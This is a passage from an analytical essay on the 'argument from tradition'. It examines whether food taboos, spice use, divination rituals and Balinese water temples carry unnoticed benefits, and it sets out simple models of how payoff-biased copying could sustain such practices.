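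Octopus may be suspect because it is hard to classify. When the researchers asked 140 adults what kind of creature squid and octopus are, 44 percent called them fish and 39 percent put them with other animals. People may readily adopt taboos on pork and other meat because meat often carries parasites. These two explanations are more speculative than the one about eels, but if any of the three is right, a taboo can arise and last for generations without protecting anyone.

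### What women say would happen

Women on Yasawa know that fish can poison people, and they connect at least some of the taboos with that danger. When asked which foods they avoid in pregnancy, 80 percent named "poison fish", "big fish" (those that have to be cut up with a bush knife), or both. According to the supplement, women agree that eating the forbidden animals would harm the baby's health but disagree about how. Their answers included that shark might give the baby rough skin and that moray eel might give it smelly joints. Many could not say because they had never known anyone to eat that fish while pregnant, and some said that nothing would happen.

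Most women thought that people would be angry with someone who broke the taboos and would advise or scold her. More than half the time, they added that people would explain to her that she could hurt her baby. They did not expect her to anger the gods.

So the third premise of the argument from tradition, that no practitioner represents the end as the reason for the practice, looks false here. The taboos supposedly exist to protect babies, and most women say that breaking them would hurt a baby. A woman who turns down moray eel for her baby's sake represents that end as her reason, even if she is wrong about the smelly joints. The same is true of the grandmother who cooks maize with lime because people get sick without it.

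The women seem to lack good evidence that the fish harm babies. Although 68 percent of mothers could describe a case in which breaking a taboo had harmed a baby, they were mostly retelling the same few incidents, often with different details. These stories gave no reason to avoid rock cod, shark or red snapper. Henrich and Henrich infer that women learn the taboo first and pick up the stories later.

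Wanting a healthy baby explains why a woman follows a list of forbidden foods, but not why the list contains the right fish. Henrich and Henrich credit generations of women who copied those they respected. A more ordinary explanation is that adults already know which fish are risky, because ciguatera has distinctive symptoms and most of them have had it. Pregnant women may just be more careful than usual about fish with a bad reputation, in which case the list could be right without anyone ever having noticed a harmed baby.

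Knowledge of which fish are poisonous does not easily explain the taboos on sharks and turtles. Villagers do not count either as "poison fish", yet nearly nine in ten women taboo them in pregnancy. Both can be toxic, so the taboos may protect against a danger that nobody on the island has recognised. But none of the 43 people who could remember which fish had last poisoned them named a shark or a turtle. Anyone who avoids big fish will avoid both animals anyway, and turtles, like octopuses, are a little hard to classify, since about a fifth of villagers do not call them fish. Researchers could measure the toxins in sharks and turtles caught near Yasawa. If many are poisonous, the women are avoiding a danger they have not identified, although they do know that they are trying to protect their babies.

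### Pregnancy taboos in India

Women in southern India give more definite reasons. Placek, Madhivanan and Hagen (2017), in *Innate food aversions and culturally transmitted food taboos in pregnant women*, interviewed 102 pregnant women in the Mysore district, 72 from farming villages and 30 from the Jenu Kurubas, former hunter-gatherers whom the government had moved out of the forest. Seventy percent named a fruit, usually papaya or jackfruit, when asked which foods they avoided because someone had told them to. Every reason they gave concerned health, chiefly miscarriage and *kembara*, a local illness that gives babies a red rash or trouble breathing. "Don't know" was also a common answer, especially among the Jenu Kurubas. Nobody mentioned conserving food or marking group identity, which some anthropologists have proposed as functions of food taboos.

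Placek and Hagen's *Fetal Protection*, an earlier study in South India, similarly found that women mostly learned from others what to avoid and wanted to protect the infant. Some women in rural India avoid tamarind and citrus because "sourness cuts the womb", according to *From counsel to consumption*. The review *Food taboos during pregnancy* cites taboos in various societies meant to prevent food poisoning, miscarriage, malformations or overly large babies. Pregnancy taboos are therefore poor examples of practices that people follow without thinking of health.

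The Mysore women had learned 76 percent of their avoidances from mothers, grandmothers and mothers-in-law. They often said they consulted doctors and health workers about diet, but they had learned only 1.4 percent of their avoidances from doctors, nurses and health workers combined. Nobody mentioned anyone like the Fijian wise women. Only three women knew somebody who had been harmed by eating a particular food in pregnancy, so nearly all of them were relying on what others had told them about the danger.

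People may also invent reasons for a taboo after adopting it. Placek and colleagues quote the anthropologists Daniel Fessler and Carlos Navarrete, who warn that the reasons people give for food taboos are at least as likely to be justifications as causes. A researcher could check this by asking a woman whether she would eat a forbidden food if a laboratory had shown that particular piece to be harmless. If she would, concern for the baby is guiding her choice. If she would still refuse, she may mainly be trying to obey the rule or avoid a scolding.

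A rule can also lose its reason as people pass it on. Placek and colleagues describe how someone who believes that papaya causes miscarriage might tell others only "do not eat papaya". Some of the "don't know" answers from Mysore might have arisen this way, even though whoever started the rule knew what it was for.

None of this shows that the taboos work. Placek and colleagues recorded what women avoided and why, but did not measure whether women who ate papaya lost more pregnancies. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* found that 56 percent of women there observed such taboos, and warns that they can lead to malnutrition.

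### Spices and hot climates

Spices look like a better example of an unnoticed benefit, because people mostly add them for the taste. Many spices also kill bacteria, which multiply faster in warm food. Billing and Sherman (1998), in *Antimicrobial Functions of Spices*, propose that this is why hot countries have spicy food. In their view, people who enjoyed spices had less food poisoning, lived longer and had more children.

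Some people have known about the benefits of spices. Billing and Sherman note that traditional societies have long used spices to preserve food, and that nearly every spice in the study is also used as a medicine somewhere. Still, cooks probably add spices like cumin mostly for flavour. It is difficult to show that spicy cooking protects anyone.

The hypothesis makes four predictions: spices should inhibit the microbes that spoil food, hot countries should use more spices, they should especially favour the strongest ones, and each region's spices should work well against its own microbes. Billing and Sherman tested these with 4,578 meat recipes from traditional cookbooks of 36 countries. All 30 spices for which they found laboratory data inhibited some bacteria, and garlic, onion, allspice and oregano inhibited every species tested. In ten countries, including India, Nigeria and Thailand,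 every recipe used at least one spice, whereas about a third of the Norwegian and Finnish recipes used none. The correlation between a country's average temperature and the share of its recipes with any spice was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Use of the strongest spices also rose with temperature, but use of the weaker ones did not. They could not test the fourth prediction because no country had a full list of its local bacteria.

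Billing and Sherman found no relationship between temperature and the number of spice species grown in a country, so hot countries do not simply have more spices to choose from. They had less success explaining why black pepper and lemon or lime juice are among the most popular flavourings, since these are among the weakest against bacteria. They suggest that pepper and citrus juice strengthen the effect of other spices.

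The biggest problem is that countries are not independent. Norway, Sweden and Denmark are all cold, and their cooking is similar because of their shared history. If their ancestors happened to prefer plain food, counting the three countries separately would turn one piece of evidence for a link between cold and plain cooking into three. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Billing and Sherman knew about it, but found that using only unrelated cultures left too few countries to analyse. They kept all 36, citing the argument that shared ancestry is more likely to obscure a real relationship than to create a false one, but that argument is unreliable when related cultures also share a climate.

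In *There is little evidence that spicy food in hot countries is an adaptation* (2021), Bromham, Skeels and colleagues repeated the test with 33,750 recipes from 70 cuisines, using methods from evolutionary biology that account for shared ancestry and proximity. Hot countries still had spicier food, but only as much as would be expected given that related and neighbouring cuisines resemble each other.

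*Why do hot countries have spicy food?* reports that spicier cooking was associated with more illness from food, but also with more illness from mosquitoes and more deaths in car accidents. Since spicy food does not cause car accidents, the most likely explanation is that countries with spicier food also tend to be poorer. National income and life expectancy predicted spiciness better than temperature or infection risk did. Vinegar and alcohol also kill microbes, but cuisines did not use more of them where the risk of infection was higher.

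Comparing dishes within each country avoids some of these problems, because meat and vegetable dishes from one cuisine share the same ancestry, climate and wealth. Meat generally spoils more dangerously, so it should get more spice if spices protect against food poisoning. According to an abstract quoted in Discover, a follow-up study found that meat recipes used more spices per dish in all 36 countries. Bromham and colleagues also found more spices in meat and seafood dishes, but those dishes had more ingredients of every kind, and meat dishes were no spicier in places with more food poisoning.

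This seriously weakens the hypothesis but does not refute it. Modern illness figures are a poor guide to the dangers people faced when they developed their recipes. If spices work, they should also reduce the illness that researchers use to measure the danger. And if one ancestral cuisine adapted to a hot climate and passed its recipes to twenty others, a method that allows for ancestry would count them as little more than a single case. Bromham and colleagues have shown that the global distribution of spicy food is weak evidence for a health benefit, but they did not test whether spices protect the people who eat them.

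Billing and Sherman estimated that recipes use enough spice to affect bacteria, but acknowledged that a spice may work less well in food than in a laboratory dish. Rosemary inhibited one common bacterium at a concentration of 0.1 percent in a laboratory medium but needed more than ten times as much in meat. They also had little evidence about how well spices' antibacterial effects survive cooking, and they inferred the health benefit without measuring it. Researchers could ask cooks to make their usual stew with and without the spices, leave both pots out for as long as the family normally would, and count the bacteria. If the spiced stew had fewer, they could then follow households that have similar incomes, water and refrigeration but season their food differently, and record who falls ill.

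## Divination and ritual: when a mistaken belief might be useful

Learning about chronic cyanide poisoning would give a Tukanoan woman one more reason to let her cassava stand for two days. But Joseph Henrich thinks people may benefit from some other practices only as long as they are wrong about how those practices work. Sometimes "it may even be important that they don't understand", he writes in a passage quoted in Equality by Lot's *Primitive (innate) ideas on randomisation, divination and lotteries* (2019). His example is a group of hunters who looked for caribou by reading cracks in a burnt bone.

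### Cracks in a shoulder blade

The Naskapi of Labrador and northern Quebec lived on caribou, fish and small game. To decide where to hunt, they heated a caribou's shoulder blade over coals until it cracked and scorched, held it in a fixed orientation, and read the marks as a map. Anthropologists call this *scapulimancy*.

In 1957 Omar Khayyam Moore proposed that the ritual worked by making the hunters unpredictable. Shallit quotes his reasoning in *Randomized Algorithms in “Primitive” Cultures*. Animals become wary when people hunt them too often, so hunters with regular habits are easy to avoid. People also find it very hard to act without a pattern, even when they try. The cracks don't depend on where earlier hunts took place, so hunters who follow them will be less regular.

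Henrich adopted the idea cautiously. In the passage that the blog Machinamenta (2019) reproduces, he writes that the cracks are "probably" random and that the rituals "may have" helped hunters avoid their own biases. Nautilus' *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith* states without this caution that the ritual helped because it sent hunters in random directions. It also claims, without evidence, that the Naskapi did not realise that caribou avoid places where other caribou have died. It would be strange if people who depended on caribou had never noticed that hunted animals grow wary.

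### When it pays to be unpredictable

Suppose there are two equally good hunting sites, and a hunter succeeds whenever he and the caribou are at the same one. He goes to the first site 70 percent of the time. If the caribou learn to avoid the site he visits more, they will always be at the second, and he will succeed on only 30 percent of his trips. If he splits his trips evenly and unpredictably, the caribou can't learn to avoid him, and he will succeed on 50 percent of his trips.

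Real hunting sites rarely offer equal odds of a kill. Suppose a hunter who meets caribou kills one 90 percent of the time on an open lakeshore but only 30 percent of the time in thick forest, and the caribou go wherever they are less likely to be killed.

| Share of trips to the lakeshore | Danger at the lakeshore | Danger in the forest | Hunter's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
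| 50% | 45% | 15% | 15% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The hunter does best when both sites are equally dangerous for his prey, so he should make only a quarter of his trips to the site where he is the better shot. If he splits his trips evenly, he catches a third less than he could.

Moore's argument has a serious gap. The cracks may be unpredictable, but nothing makes them point to the lakeshore a quarter of the time. Perhaps hunters copied others whose rules for reading bones happened to bring in more game, but each rule would need about 200 hunts before the difference between 15 and 22.5 percent could be clearly distinguished from luck, and the herds would move in the meantime.

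Randomising can also do harm. If caribou spend 70 percent of their time at the lakeshore whatever the hunter does, always going there will find them on 70 percent of his trips, while tossing a coin to decide where to go will find them on only half.

### Whether the Naskapi randomised

According to the anthropologist Frank Speck, whom Shallit also quotes, Naskapi hunters saw rivers, lakes, trails, camps and animals in the burn marks on the bones, and the reading depended on the "cunning and ingeniousness of the practitioner". A hunter who knew the country well could easily have seen in the marks the valley he already favoured.

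In *Divination: "Adaptive" from Whose Perspective?* (1983), Vollweiler and Sanchez object that the hunters did not randomise, that caribou numbers do not rise and fall with human hunting, and that no society is known to get its food more randomly because of divination. They also argue that people everywhere steer the results through their own choices. Their point about caribou numbers is the weakest, since a herd can avoid hunters even if hunting does not affect its size. The point about steering is much stronger, because even a little steering would spoil the randomising effect.

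Suppose a random bone points to each of two equal sites half the time. If it points to the hunters' favourite, they accept the reading. If it points to the other site, they ask for a second reading, which confirms the first half the time. If it does not, they start again. The hunters will end up at their favourite site on two trips out of three, so if the caribou avoid that site, the hunters' success rate will fall from 50 to 33 percent.

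Nobody seems to have recorded a series of Naskapi readings together with where the hunters then went and what they killed. Moore reasoned from a description of the ritual and showed only that randomising could help under certain conditions. The ritual also had uses that his theory does not cover. According to the Field Museum's *shoulder blade*, the neighbouring Montagnais of Lake St. John consulted oracles about the weather, illness and personal matters as well as hunting. Being unpredictable gives no advantage with the weather, which does not adapt to what people do.

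Even if Moore were right, the case would not fit the argument from tradition very well. The ritual's supposed purpose was to find caribou, and the hunters had exactly that in mind. They would have misunderstood only how the ritual helped. The goal they did represent, catching caribou, would still have started and guided every hunt, even if being unpredictable counts as a smaller goal that nobody represented.

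The hunters also may not have needed a mistaken belief to benefit from the ritual. Tax offices pick some returns to audit at random and know why they do it. According to Nautilus, Henrich worries that people who stopped believing in the bones would go back to following their intuitions. That is a reasonable worry about someone who gives up the belief without learning another reason for the practice. But a hunter who understood the value of being unpredictable could keep burning bones, and would have a good reason not to ask for a second reading.

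### Omen birds in Borneo

The Kantu', who farm in the forests of Borneo, clear new fields every year and choose the sites by watching birds. Cognition and Culture's *Random choice among the Kantu, swidden agriculturalists of Kalimantan* reproduces part of an essay by Michael Schulson about the anthropologist Michael Dove, who went to study the Kantu' in the 1970s. The Kantu' regard seven kinds of bird, including the scarlet-rumped trogon and the rufous piculet, as sons-in-law of God. A farmer walks through the forest until he meets the right combination of these birds, and clears his field there.

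Dove expected the birds to indicate good soil or some other useful feature of the land. He measured the harvests and found no correlation between them and the omens, according to the longer extract in The New Inquiry's *eliminate all reasons from a decision*.

He later proposed, in *Uncertainty, Humility, and Adaptation in the Tropical Forest* (1993), that the omens were useful because they had nothing to do with the land. Rainfall and flooding in Borneo are hard to predict, and farmers who trusted last year's experience might all make the same mistake. If everyone moved to low ground after a dry year, one flood could destroy every field. Following omens would scatter the households across different kinds of site, so that some would have rice in any year.

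One advantage of this idea over Moore's is that it does not need exact proportions. Almost any mixture of sites is safer than no mixture, provided that households with rice help those without. It also fits the third premise better, because each farmer's aim is a good harvest for his own household, and he may never have thought about spreading the risk across the community.

The evidence for Dove's proposal is thin, though. His measurements rule out the theory that the birds pick good land, but useless omens would also show no correlation with harvests. The farmer also decides where to walk, so he may choose the kind of forest himself and leave only the exact spot to the birds. Researchers have not yet done the necessary test, which is to compare the sites the omens selected with the ones the same farmers would have picked without them, and see whether fewer households went hungry in bad years.

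### Why people trust diviners

Henrich has since helped develop an explanation of divination that does not require it to be useful. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, argue that people consult diviners for accurate information and keep doing so because they overestimate how often they get it.

People who use divination often check the answers, which would be pointless if they only wanted comfort or an excuse. Greek generals repeated their divinations before important decisions. Among the Yi of Sichuan, in south-western China, a diviner reads the bubbles around an egg yolk to learn which animal a sick person should sacrifice. A client who doubts the answer can have a second diviner check it by burning a sheep's shoulder blade, and if the cracks are unfavourable, the client starts again. Hong and Henrich interviewed 76 villagers among the Yi and the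 Wa, a people in neighbouring Yunnan, and 96 percent thought some diviners were better than others.

Shallit describes a stricter check used by the Azande of central Africa. They gave poison to a chicken and took its death or survival as the answer to a question. They then poisoned a second chicken, and accepted the verdict only if one bird died and the other lived. If the poison kills 70 percent of chickens, the first dies and the second lives 21 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.3), and the reverse happens equally often. The two accepted outcomes are therefore equally likely, as in a fair coin toss, even when the poison kills more than half the chickens. That would be ideal for Moore's hunters, but the Azande wanted true answers, and a coin toss provides no information about the truth.

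Hong and Henrich asked 47 Yi adults how often divination and magic work. On average, they said 64 percent of the time, and only 9 percent said never. Hong and Henrich then built a computer model to see how a population could come to believe in a technique that succeeds only 10 percent of the time. Each simulated person starts with some expectation and adjusts it after trying the technique, hearing other people's results and seeing who else uses it, but never checks whether the technique does better than chance.

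The technique's reputation can rise for several reasons. If it initially seems plausible, the average belief in its success settles as high as 34 percent, because each new generation starts with the same favourable expectation. People may also keep quiet about failures. A diviner who guesses the sex of 100 unborn babies will be right about 50 times. If people mention all the successes but only 20 of the failures, the diviner will seem to be right 71 percent of the time.

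Onlookers can also overestimate how much a client trusts divination. A sick man who values a cure at ten times the diviner's fee should pay if he thinks divination has more than a one-in-ten chance of curing him. Neighbours who see him pay may assume he is far more confident than that. The overestimate can grow when their children see them paying too.

The model shows that divination could last for centuries without helping anybody, though it does not prove that this happened among the Yi. Divination's age and popularity therefore cannot support Moore's theory or Dove's. The interviews also make steering more likely. *Instrumentality, empiricism, and rationality in Nuosu divination* (Hong and Henrich, 2025) describes how the Nuosu, a Yi people, judge the outcomes and refine their methods over time. Hunters who did the same with their bones would tend to bring back the habits that the bones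 were supposed to remove.

### Benefits that depend on belief

Other suggested benefits of divination depend more obviously on people believing in it. Hong (2025), in *Divination*, surveys theories that it settles disputes, strengthens rulers or calms anxiety. According to one theory, people who let a diviner choose where they build a house are less likely to quarrel with their relatives, because the site determines whether they stay near them or move away, and the diviner makes that decision less personal. Hong argues that such benefits depend on the belief that divination gives true answers. For example, a good omen will not encourage soldiers who think their general made it up.

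Medieval trials by ordeal may be the clearest example of a useful mistake. The accused had to hold a hot iron, for example, and people expected God to protect the innocent. The economist Peter Leeson argues in *Ordeals* (2012) that the guilty would therefore confess or settle, while the innocent would agree to the test. Priests who knew this could arrange for most of those who agreed to pass. If he is right, the ordeal separated the guilty from the innocent only because the accused mistakenly believed that God decided the result, and it would have stopped working once they learned that priests did. But in his account the priests understood why the ordeal worked, so it isn't a tradition whose rationale no practitioner understands.

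### Water temples in Bali

Ritual and practical benefit are also closely connected in Bali, where researchers have measured much more. Rice farmers there belong to associations called *subaks*, which share irrigation water. Groups of subaks meet at water temples, where they make offerings and agree on when each will plant.

The schedule has to balance the risk of pests against the risk of water shortage. If neighbouring farmers all plant together, their fields also lie empty together, and the insects and rats that eat rice have no planted field nearby to move to. But then everyone needs water at the same time, and the river may not have enough. If farmers plant at different times, the water goes further, but pests can move from one field to the next all year.

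*Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2005) reduces the problem to a game between an upstream and a downstream farmer. For example, if a full harvest is 100, planting at the same time might reduce the downstream farmer's harvest by 30 for lack of water, while planting at different times might reduce each farmer's harvest by 20 through pest damage.

| Arrangement | Upstream harvest | Downstream harvest |
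|---|---|---|
| Plant at different times | 80 | 80 |
| Plant together, upstream takes water first | 100 | 70 |
| Plant together and share the shortage | 85 | 85 |

The upstream farmer wants to plant together, but the downstream farmer does better by refusing unless he gets more water. Both are better off sharing water and planting together than planting separately. The pests therefore give the upstream farmer a selfish reason to share water.

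The anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer had earlier simulated 172 subaks along two rivers, in *Emergent Properties of Balinese Water Temple Networks* (1993). Harvests were best when subaks coordinated in groups about the size of the real temple networks, and worse when each planted alone or all planted at once. When Lansing and Kremer then let each subak copy whichever neighbour had the best harvest, groups much like the real ones formed. This payoff-biased copying shows how a good schedule for a whole valley could arise without anyone planning it.

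In *Coordination in irrigation systems* (2007), Marco Janssen re-examined the model and found that how easily coordination arises depends on how pests spread and how farmers make decisions. In *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (2017), Lansing, Thurner and colleagues compared a similar model with satellite images of Bali. In both, fields planted in step formed many small patches and a few very large ones. The match is encouraging, though other processes can produce the same distribution.

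There is more direct historical evidence that the temple schedules help. In the 1970s the Indonesian government urged farmers to plant new rice varieties as often as they could, regardless of the schedules. Water shortages and severe pest outbreaks followed, and many farmers went back to the temple schedules. The new varieties and pesticides may have caused some of the damage, so the effect of abandoning the schedules can't be fully separated from other causes. The episode is still a stronger test of the practice than any researchers have reported for the Naskapi or the Kantu'.

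The farmers understood a good deal of this. When Lansing and his colleagues asked them whether pests or water shortages were the bigger problem, upstream farmers worried more about pests and downstream farmers more about water, much as the game predicts. They plant together partly to keep pests down. Religion may make the agreements easier to enforce, especially when somebody upstream is tempted to take too much water, but the farmers do not need to be mistaken about irrigation for the system to work.

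The farmers may not have had the pattern across a whole valley in mind. A subak can seek a good harvest and an agreement with its neighbours without anyone choosing the best size for a temple network. The good overall result then comes from many smaller goals, each of which someone has in mind.

### How well the cases fit the argument

None of these cases supports all three premises well. The Balinese farmers could see that the temple schedules worked. This helps explain why they returned to the schedules, but it also means they had the benefit in mind. The Kantu' are less likely to have thought of the benefit that Dove proposes, but nobody has shown that they receive it.

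| Practice | It serves the end | This helps explain why it persists | No practitioner has the end in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naskapi bone-reading | Possible but unmeasured | No direct evidence | False for catching caribou, plausible for being unpredictable |
| Kantu' bird omens | Plausible but unmeasured | No direct evidence | Plausible for spreading risk across households |
| Yi and Wa divination about illness | Unlikely | Misjudged accuracy is a better explanation | False, since clients want a correct diagnosis |
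| Balinese water temples | Well supported | Fairly well supported | False for pests and water, plausible for the pattern across a valley |

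## How an unnoticed benefit can keep a practice going

People can't choose to keep up a custom because of a benefit they haven't noticed. Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson think the benefit can still help the custom spread through payoff-biased copying, in which people imitate those who are more successful. If they are right, the benefit helps explain why the practice persists, as the argument from tradition requires. How often this happens depends on how large the benefit is and how soon other people can see its effects.

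### A model of copying

Imagine a village where some people soak a poisonous root for longer than others do. Longer soaking prevents an illness, but nobody has made the connection. In each round of copying, every villager compares himself with one other person, whom he meets at random. If p is the share of villagers who soak for longer, and p′ is their share one round later, then:

p′ = p + s p(1 − p)

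Here p(1 − p) is the chance that a villager soaks briefly and meets someone who soaks for longer. The reverse meeting is equally likely. A villager may switch to long soaking after the first kind of meeting or give it up after the second, and s is the chance of switching in the first case minus the chance of giving it up in the second.

Suppose that 31 percent of long soakers are visibly ill, compared with 35 percent of short soakers, and that a sick villager who meets a healthy one copies that person's habits half the time. A short soaker who meets a long soaker will switch 12.1 percent of the time (0.35 × 0.69 × 0.5), and a long soaker who meets a short soaker will switch 10.1 percent of the time (0.31 × 0.65 × 0.5). The difference, s, is 0.02, which equals the rate of copying multiplied by the gap in visible illness (0.5 × 0.04). Villagers can produce this difference without knowing what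 the soaking does, as long as they see who is well and copy enough of that person's habits to include the soaking.

With s at 0.02, long soaking spreads from 5 to 95 percent of the village in about 295 rounds. If people reconsider their habits every year, that takes about three centuries. If they learn once in childhood and never change, each round is a generation of 25 years, and the spread takes more than 7,000 years. Mesoamerican cooks have probably treated maize with lime for some 3,000 years, or 120 generations. In that time, the same s would bring a practice from 5 percent of people to only 37 percent. To reach 95 percent, s would have to be about 0.05, which is plausible for a practice that prevents a disease as serious as pellagra.

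A practice can also spread without anyone noticing who is healthy or copying successful people, if families who follow it raise more children and teach it to them. For small advantages the equation is nearly the same, and an s of 0.02 means that these families raise 102 children for every 100 in other families. But each round takes a generation, and preventing an illness that strikes people after their children have grown up does little to help the practice spread. Henrich and Henrich accept that this process alone can maintain a practice only if abandoning it does a lot of damage.

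### Small benefits, mistakes and luck

The slower an illness is to appear, the smaller s is. If only a tenth of the illness that soaking prevents has appeared by the time people decide whom to copy, the visible gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 0.4. Then s is 0.002, and the practice needs about 2,940 rounds to spread instead of 295. The same happens if the illness is a tenth as common. This kind of copying therefore works worst for practices that prevent chronic harms, which are the best examples of practices with an unnoticed benefit.

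People also forget and make mistakes. Suppose that in each round a share m of the long soakers slip back to short soaking. The share of the village that soaks for longer then settles at 1 − m/s. If s is 0.02, half the village will soak for longer when 1 percent slip back each round, and the practice will die out when 2 percent do. If s is only 0.002, the practice will die out when just 0.2 percent slip back.

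Henrich and Henrich argue that a population can stay close to the best set of practices even if only a few learners look beyond their families to more successful people. This holds as long as mistakes are rare enough. But when few people copy the successful, their copying does little to spread better practices, and even a low rate of mistakes can cancel out its effect.

In small communities luck matters too. The villages that Henrich and Henrich studied in Fiji have between 100 and 250 people. Suppose that in a village of N people, each member of a new generation copies someone from the last, with a slight preference for those who do better. If one person starts a new habit, a standard formula from population genetics gives the chance that everyone will eventually have it:

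(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

For a village of 200, the results are:

| Effect of the habit | s | Chance that everyone adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.02 | 3.9% |
| Slightly helpful | 0.002 | 0.7% |
| None | 0 | 0.5% |
| Slightly harmful | −0.002 | 0.3% |
| Harmful | −0.02 | 0.001% |

A new habit with a clear benefit is about eight times as likely to take over as a useless one, though most helpful habits still disappear. A slight benefit makes little difference, and slightly harmful habits take over nearly half as often as slightly helpful ones. Slight benefits matter more in larger populations. Among 2,000 people, a slightly helpful habit is also about eight times as likely to take over as a useless one.

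Real people may not copy as readily as these imaginary villagers. Walker, Segovia Martín and colleagues (2021) point out in *Maintenance of prior behaviour can enhance cultural selection* that people in experiments mostly stick to what they were already doing, and that those who learn from others don't always base their choices on results. Their simulations suggest that keeping old habits can still help good variants spread. One plausible reason is that people who rarely switch are less likely to drop a good habit by accident.

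### Judgement and competition between groups

Copying successful people is only one way for a useful practice to spread. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Boyd and Richerson distinguish it from *guided variation*, in which people improve a practice by their own trial and judgement and pass on the improved version. If a share a of the people who lack a practice work it out for themselves in each round, then:

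p′ = p + a(1 − p)

Guided variation is much faster than copying at the start. When 5 percent of people have the practice and a is 0.02, guided variation adds 1.9 percentage points in one round, whereas copying with s at 0.02 adds less than 0.1. Unlike copying, it can also start when nobody has the practice.

Through guided variation, people can deliberately improve only what they can judge, so any hidden benefit it produces is accidental. One could arise, for example, if cooks process their cassava for taste, as Mercier and Morin suspect, and the tastier bread also contains less cyanide.

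Whole groups may also compete. *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection* explains that selection between groups requires them to differ, pass on their differences, and succeed or fail partly because of them. Some proposed benefits of divination could keep it going only through a process like this. If choosing sites by bird omens scatters the fields of the Kantu' in Borneo, the whole community is safer from floods. But a farmer who ignored the omens and chose the most promising site would still get rice from his neighbours in a bad year. Copying the farmers with the best harvests might therefore weaken the custom, while communities that kept it could outlast those that did not.

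Selection between groups is slow. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated from the rate at which groups died out in New Guinea that a single trait that helps groups would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. The anthropologist Manvir Singh cites this estimate in *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold* (2025) as a reason to doubt that the process explains much. Since that estimate, theorists have proposed faster versions, in which people move to successful groups or imitate them, but Singh thinks the importance of migration is still unproven.

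Sometimes people know what helps their group. Singh describes how young Mexican American inmates at a Californian prison formed a new kind of gang in 1957 to defend themselves. Unlike the loose cliques before it, the gang had exclusive, lifelong membership. It came to dominate the prison, and other inmates formed similar gangs to compete with it. The strongest form of organisation spread, as group selection would predict, but its founders had intended it to be strong.

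### When an effect explains its own cause

In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, Merton (1957) complained that his fellow sociologists confused people's motives with the effects of what they did. He divided the effects that help a group or person adapt into *manifest functions*, which people intend and recognise, and *latent functions*, which they neither intend nor recognise. His best-known example is the Hopi rain ceremony. He wrote that calling it a superstition does not explain it. The ceremony gathers the scattered members of the group and may strengthen their sense of belonging together, even though it does not bring rain.

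These definitions leave out some ordinary cases. A woman might know that letting cassava stand makes it safer, but do it only because she likes sour bread. She recognises the effect without intending it, so safety is neither a manifest nor a latent function of what she does. An effect can also be a latent function without influencing whether people continue the practice. The Hopi may feel closer to one another after a ceremony but hold the next one only because the fields are dry.

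The social theorist Jon Elster (1984), in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, asks for more. In his view, a pattern of behaviour is explained by an effect that benefits a group only if all of the following are true:

1. The behaviour really has the effect.
2. The effect is good for the group.
3. The people who produce the behaviour do not intend the effect.
4. The group does not recognise the effect, or at least does not recognise what causes it.
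5. The effect keeps the behaviour going through a causal loop that passes through the group.

People often forget that a benefit can explain why a practice continues only if the benefit somehow leads to more of the practice. *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (Williams 2004), a set of annotated seminar notes, discusses a study in which children who ate breakfast did better at school. Even if breakfast was the cause, good marks would explain why the children ate it only if doing well at school somehow led to more breakfasts. Elster accepts that competition between firms can create this kind of feedback loop, since firms with profitable habits survive whether or not their managers chose those habits for profit.

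The copying model explains how an unnoticed benefit could keep a practice going, but researchers still need to show that this happens in a particular place. For the Fijian food taboos, they would have to show that women with healthier babies become the ones others copy. The evidence so far is that villagers respect older women who know about plants.

Elster also objects to Marxists who explain whatever a government does by its benefits to capitalism, and who appeal to long-term benefits whenever the short-term effects are bad. He argues that if a policy survives because of its effects, early harm should end it before any later benefit arrives. Only someone acting on purpose, he says, can take "one step backwards in order to take two steps forwards".

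This looks like a serious problem for cassava processing, which takes women hours of work every day and prevents some illnesses that would take decades to appear. But learners can look past a practice's first results by copying older people who are still strong and have healthy children. They are then comparing whole lives, which include both the early drawbacks and the late benefits. Henrich and Henrich expect learners to prefer to copy older people. The objection is much stronger when people give up a practice as soon as it becomes inconvenient, as women in Bandundu did with long soaking.

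The philosopher G. A. Cohen thinks Elster asks for too much. His reply, which appeared in Spanish as *Réplica a "marxismo funcionalismo y teoría de juegos" de Elster* (1986), defends explanations that use consequences to explain causes. In an example that Williams quotes, someone might correctly say that giraffes developed long necks because long necks helped them feed, without being able to say how this benefit led to the necks' development. To support such a claim, Cohen would check parallel cases to see whether the feature appears where it would be useful and is absent where it would not.

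People can sometimes know that a benefit sustains a practice before they know how it does so. Katz's comparison of maize-growing societies is evidence of this kind, but the societies that most needed niacin also had the most tough hulls to remove. The most informative cases would be societies that ate maize every day but got plenty of niacin from meat or fish. If they used just as much lime, its usefulness in cooking would probably be enough to explain the custom. If they mostly did not use it, preventing pellagra would look more important, even if nobody could yet explain how that benefit kept the custom going.

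Schwartz (2022), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's emphasis on mechanisms, though meant as a criticism of functional explanations, supports them better than Cohen's approach does. The theory of cultural evolution illustrates this well. Elster asked how an unintended benefit could maintain a behaviour, and one clear answer is that people copy those who are successful.

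### Practices that are attractive or seem to work

A custom may also persist for reasons that have nothing to do with its benefits. According to the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the cognitive scientist Olivier Morin, people usually reconstruct a tradition rather than copy it exactly, and their mistakes tend to go in the same direction. Sperber's example, which Singh retells, is *Little Red Riding Hood*. Someone who heard the story without its happy ending would probably add one when retelling it. When such changes lead towards a particular version, Sperber calls that version a *cultural attractor*.

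A habit can become common and stay common without any benefit. If 3 percent of the people who lack it pick it up in each round, and 1 percent of those who have it lose it, the share of people with the habit will settle at three-quarters (0.03 / 0.04). An observer who saw how stable and popular the custom was might start looking for its function, even though none is needed to explain it.

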